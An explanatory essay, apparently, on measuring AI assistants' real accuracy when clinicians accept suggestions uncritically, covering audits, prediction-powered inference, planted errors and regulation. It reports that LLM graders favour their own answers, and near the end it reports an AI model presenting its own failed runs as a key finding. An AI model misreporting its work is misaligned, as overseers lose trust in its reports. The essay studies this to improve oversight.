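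Suppose a language model grades every draft in the log and marks 82% of them correct. The pharmacists check 400 drafts, this time drawn from the whole log, and find 322 correct (80.5%). The model had marked 332 of the same drafts correct (83%), so it overstates accuracy by 2.5 points, and the corrected estimate is 82% minus 2.5 points, or 79.5%. This is a point lower than the pharmacists' 80.5% because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of drafts that the model marked correct than the whole log does.

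The gain depends on how good the predictions are. If the model marks 95% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones as correct, the margin of error on accuracy falls from 3.9 points to 3.2, about the same reduction as having the pharmacists check another 200 drafts.

Clicks can also serve as the predictions, with an acceptance counting as a prediction that the draft is correct. At the second hospital this makes the estimate less precise, widening the margin to 4.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and adds a setting, *λ*, that controls how much weight the predictions get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation, gives the formula:

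estimate = *λ* × (average prediction in the unaudited log) + average in the audit of (truth − *λ* × prediction)

With *λ* at zero, the formula ignores the predictions and gives the audit's result. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the predictions are poor, and a well-chosen *λ* makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. But the gain in precision is limited by how much information the clicks contain. With the best *λ*, the second hospital's 10,000 clicks add about as much precision as auditing three more drafts. At the first hospital, where physicians reject half of the wrong drafts, the same number of clicks would add about as much as auditing 100 more.

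Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, use house-price data to show two ways that prediction-powered inference can go wrong. First, reusing a model's training data for the correction produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. A hospital would make this mistake if it trained its grader on the pharmacists' verdicts and then used the same verdicts to measure the grader's error. Second, when the chance of having a label depended on the unknown answer itself, every method they tried gave biased estimates, including a plain average of the labelled cases. If pharmacists checked only the drafts that patients complained about, no formula could correct the estimate.

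### Who does the checking

The audit also fails if the assistant has persuaded the reviewers. Suppose the pharmacists read each draft before opening the chart and, persuaded by the same fluent wording as the physicians, miss half of the errors in the accepted drafts but catch every error in the rejected ones. The hospital would then estimate that 89% of its drafts were correct and that *b* was 82%, overrating both the assistant and the physicians.

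Radiology departments can monitor an AI tool by comparing its output with radiologists' reports. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) treat the report as a "surrogate for ground truth" in continuous monitoring in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They caution that such labels may not be as strong as those from the original validation studies. If the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, the comparison suffers from incorporation bias. It can also fail to reveal that the tool is getting worse, because agreement will hold steady or rise if radiologists defer to the tool more. For AI that works without supervision, Brady and colleagues suggest occasionally comparing random samples with ground truth, and the same check would help when radiologists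 review the AI's output.

An AI grader costs much less than a pharmacist, but it can favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians and then rank the anonymous answers. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the average ranking the other seven gave it.

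All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers were among the weakest, and the average advantage was 1.22 places out of eight. Neither grading criteria nor hiding which model had written each answer removed the bias, and revealing the names weakened it slightly. The true advantage could be higher, because each model's seven comparison judges included another model from the same company, which may share some of its preferences. In simulated conversations with patients, the advantage was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

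The other seven models may have been wrong about which answers were better. In an audit, though, a model grading its own draft may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Appearance can sway graders too. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers still scored well when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Ansari and colleagues also cite evidence that AI graders may favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones, and that this preference depends more on length and wording than on whether the grader can tell who wrote the answer. A hospital that let its AI assistant choose between the assistant's drafts and physicians' replies could end up keeping the worse answers.

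Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of graders from different model families. This should reduce favouritism, but it will help less with errors that most models make, such as relying on an outdated guideline. A human audit can correct for a grader's average bias whatever its cause, provided the hospital repeats the audit when it changes the assistant or the grader.

### Asking first and withholding suggestions

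The operator can provide an independent judgment if they give it before the suggestion appears. A radiologist might enter a diagnosis, see the AI's, and then enter a final one. The department would know who changed their mind and could send disagreements to a third reader.

Checking only the disagreements misses cases where the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 80% of 1,000 scans, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 320 scans and agree on 680, and 40 of the agreed answers will be wrong. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, the number will be higher. The third reader should therefore also check a random sample of the agreements.

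Asking first also takes up the time the assistant was supposed to save. A busy radiologist who knows the AI's answer is coming may enter a hasty guess, which will make the AI seem more helpful than it is. The full method is impractical for drafted replies, since a physician who has already written a reply doesn't need a draft. The hospital could instead ask for only the critical decision, such as the dose, and only on a random one in twenty messages.

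The hospital could also have the assistant draft a reply to every message but hide a random 5% of the drafts, or 500 out of 10,000. Physicians would answer those messages without the assistant's influence, and pharmacists could compare their replies with the hidden drafts. The hospital could then compare how patients fared with and without the assistant.

That last comparison needs a large sample. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome, as in the Kenyan trial, about ten of the 500 patients treated without the assistant would have one, but chance alone could make that number four or 16. The comparison would measure only the average effect, so it wouldn't show which suggestions were wrong. Operators may also avoid cases where the assistant is withheld, as METR's developers did when they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

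The comparison may also become less fair over time. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists can lose their skill at a task that a tool has taken over. After a few years, a department that withheld the tool would be comparing it with radiologists who were out of practice, so the tool might look valuable partly because relying on it had weakened their skills.

### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes such as biopsy results, software defects and patients' recoveries can settle questions that expert reviewers can't. Brady and colleagues note that for some risk scores, following patients over time is the only way to test validity. But a company that frequently updates its assistant will have replaced the version that made a suggestion by the time the outcome is known, so it needs to store the version number with each suggestion.

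Organisations also have to follow up people who don't come back. A patient who received the wrong dose may have recovered anyway, gone to another clinic or died, and the hospital's record could be blank in all three cases. The Kenyan researchers telephoned patients for this reason. A hospital that can't call everyone will learn more from calling a random sample than from counting the patients who return.

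### Planted errors

A hospital can measure *b* without waiting if it plants errors itself. Airport security has a well-developed system for doing this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how machines at many airports project a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag. The system records how the screener responds and gives feedback.

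The method measures screeners' performance, which can't be done with real threats because they hardly ever appear. It also makes targets less rare, so screeners are less likely to miss them.

A hospital could plant a wrong dose in one of every 200 drafts and have the software stop those replies before they reach patients. If physicians accepted 45 of the 50 planted errors in 10,000 drafts, *b* would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Planting errors is also a good way to study dangers too rare for a random audit, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command.

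The results are more informative about a department than about any one person. A physician who catches eight of ten planted errors scores 80%, but the margin of error is roughly 25 points. Airports have a similar problem assessing individual screeners. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examines how well these data measure performance.

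The biggest risk is that the planted errors don't resemble the real ones. Suppose the second hospital plants tenfold overdoses, which are fairly easy to spot, and physicians accept only half of them. If the hospital puts a *b* of 50% into the Rogan–Gladen formula with its 94% acceptance rate and an *a* of 95%, it will conclude that 98% of its drafts are correct, when the true figure is 80%.

It would do better to plant real errors from its own audit, adapted to new patients. About nine in ten should come from drafts that physicians had accepted, to match the mix in the log. Using only errors from accepted drafts would overstate *b*, because it would leave out the errors that physicians are good at catching.

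Even realistic planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Physicians who know the hospital is testing them may read more carefully. This benefits patients while the testing continues, but the resulting *b* won't apply to a hospital that doesn't plant errors. The software must also keep the planted drafts out of the patient's record and any training data, or the test will contaminate both.

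### Making each acceptance more informative

Organisations can also try to widen the gap between *a* and *b*, so that acceptance is stronger evidence that a suggestion is correct. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether asking people for reasons helps. Students in a data science course at a US university each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. One cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references.

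Sixty-five students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two because half of the suggestions were flawed.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted (*a*) | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted (*b*) | 65% | 41% |
| Acceptance rate (*A*) | 73% | 64% |
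| Accepted suggestions that were flawed | 45% | 32% |

The drop from 65% to 41% came without a matching loss of sound suggestions. The rise from 81% to 86% could be due to chance. The gap between *a* and *b* grew from 16 points to 45, so the acceptance rate became a much better guide to quality. But the rate fell by about nine points, and a company that tracked only acceptance would probably have concluded that the assistant had got worse, when operators were making better decisions.

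Requiring more clicks did not have the same effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. All the students had seen a note saying that AI can make mistakes.

Tao and colleagues conclude that asking for a reason caused the improvement. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time. Excluding students who accepted everything, those who gave reasons spent a median of 297 seconds on their decisions, compared with 121 seconds for those who didn't. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were wrong. If so, the effect could fade once the request became routine.

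The students' reasons often had little substance. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some repeated the suggestion's own arguments, much as the analysts who used Claude Code did. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, which is a poor reason to reject evidence. Logging reasons can therefore improve decisions even if the log doesn't reliably show how people made them.

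A physician who handles 80 messages a day would spend almost half an hour writing reasons, at about 22 extra seconds per decision. Real suggestions are also flawed far less than half the time, so each reason would bring less benefit than in the classroom. A hospital might ask for reasons only when a draft recommends a drug or changes a dose.

A 2026 trial instead gave some physicians a warning tied to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly resembles that of the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, but this trial compared physicians who saw only the recommendations with physicians who also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's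 accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average of three language models from different families.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group with the cues (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The trial's main result is a reasoning score, not an acceptance rate, so it can't show whether *b* fell, *a* rose or both.

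The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers planted the errors, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a real assistant makes a mistake on a hard case, other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT had made on its own.

### Marked records and untouched test sets

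Independent judgments are useful later only if people can find them. A hospital should store each suggestion with the assistant's version, the time the operator saw the suggestion and what they did next. A label such as "AI-assisted" is too crude because it might not distinguish a radiologist who entered a diagnosis before opening the AI's output, and so judged independently, from one who opened the output first.

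Marking the records that an assistant influenced lets developers exclude them, but excluding them can distort the data in another way. If physicians answer simple questions themselves and start from a draft for complicated ones, the unmarked records will be mostly simple questions. A model would then be trained or tested on few of the cases where physicians want help. Withholding suggestions at random avoids this problem, because physicians then answer a representative sample of messages without a draft.

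Test sets need the most protection because a contaminated one can make the wrong model look best. Brady and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of held-out cases and running the tool on it routinely. They describe a commercial breast-screening tool whose update substantially changed the share of women it would call back, so users had to recalibrate it. A hospital that ran both versions on the same held-out mammograms would see such a change before it affected anyone.

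A fixed set can't reveal that the patients or scanners have changed, so Brady and colleagues also call for re-evaluation on up-to-date local cases at least once a year. The labels can become contaminated again if the department already uses the tool when it writes the new reports, so the new cases need labels from biopsies or from readers who haven't seen the tool's output.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

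The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The high-risk requirements are among the last parts of the Act to take effect.

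The Act comes closest to requiring a second judgment in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But both may be looking at the match the system proposed, so their judgments may not be independent of the system.

None of these articles expressly requires performance data to come from outcomes the system did not influence. A provider could log every click and report how often radiologists agreed with its tool without knowing how often the tool was right.

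Guidance on medical devices is more relevant, though it is mostly advisory. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators call for test data independent of the training data, reference standards based on the best available methods, and attention to how well the human and the AI perform together. They also ask developers to monitor released models and manage the risks of retraining. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on change-control plans, which let a manufacturer get certain updates authorized in advance if it explains how it will test them.

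Incident reports are another source of outcomes. Brady and colleagues quote UK guidance that says manufacturers should report failures such as missing signs of acute stroke on a brain scan. But somebody has to notice the failure first, so errors that operators accepted will tend to go unreported.

### Matching the check to the task

The best check depends on what the organisation wants to know, how much expert time it can spare and how long it can wait.

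| Task | Check | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted replies to patients | Random audit of accepted and rejected drafts against the chart | Expert time for each draft | Days or weeks |
| Code | Hidden tests, then later fixes traced to the original change | Writing tests and tracing fixes | Minutes for tests, months for fixes |
| An agent's requests for permission | Planted dangerous commands that cannot run | Designing realistic commands | None |
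| Reading scans | A diagnosis before the AI's output appears, with a third reader for disagreements and some agreements | Extra reading time | Days |
| Cancer screening | Biopsies and cancers found between screenings | Following every patient | One to two years |
| Whether an assistant helps overall | Random withholding with follow-up | Losing the assistant's help on some cases | Weeks to years |
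| Analysis with several defensible methods | Randomly changing which method the assistant recommends | Preparing a fair case for each method | Days |
| Design, planning and other open-ended work | Grading against criteria set for human work | Expert grading time | Days |

The last two rows cover work without a single right answer. Randomly changing the recommendation, as in the experiment with the analysts, measures only the assistant's influence. Grading against agreed criteria is a better measure of quality. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, which the researchers counted as failure because they would have rejected or revised the same work from a person.

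Checking work against criteria can reveal errors that a confident write-up would hide. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion might well have accepted it.

An average score can still mislead, because a model may meet the easy criteria and fail the one that matters, such as whether anyone could carry out the proposed experiment. Hong and colleagues therefore treat only a score of 100% as grounds for handing over a task. They dropped the task of making basic charts from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.
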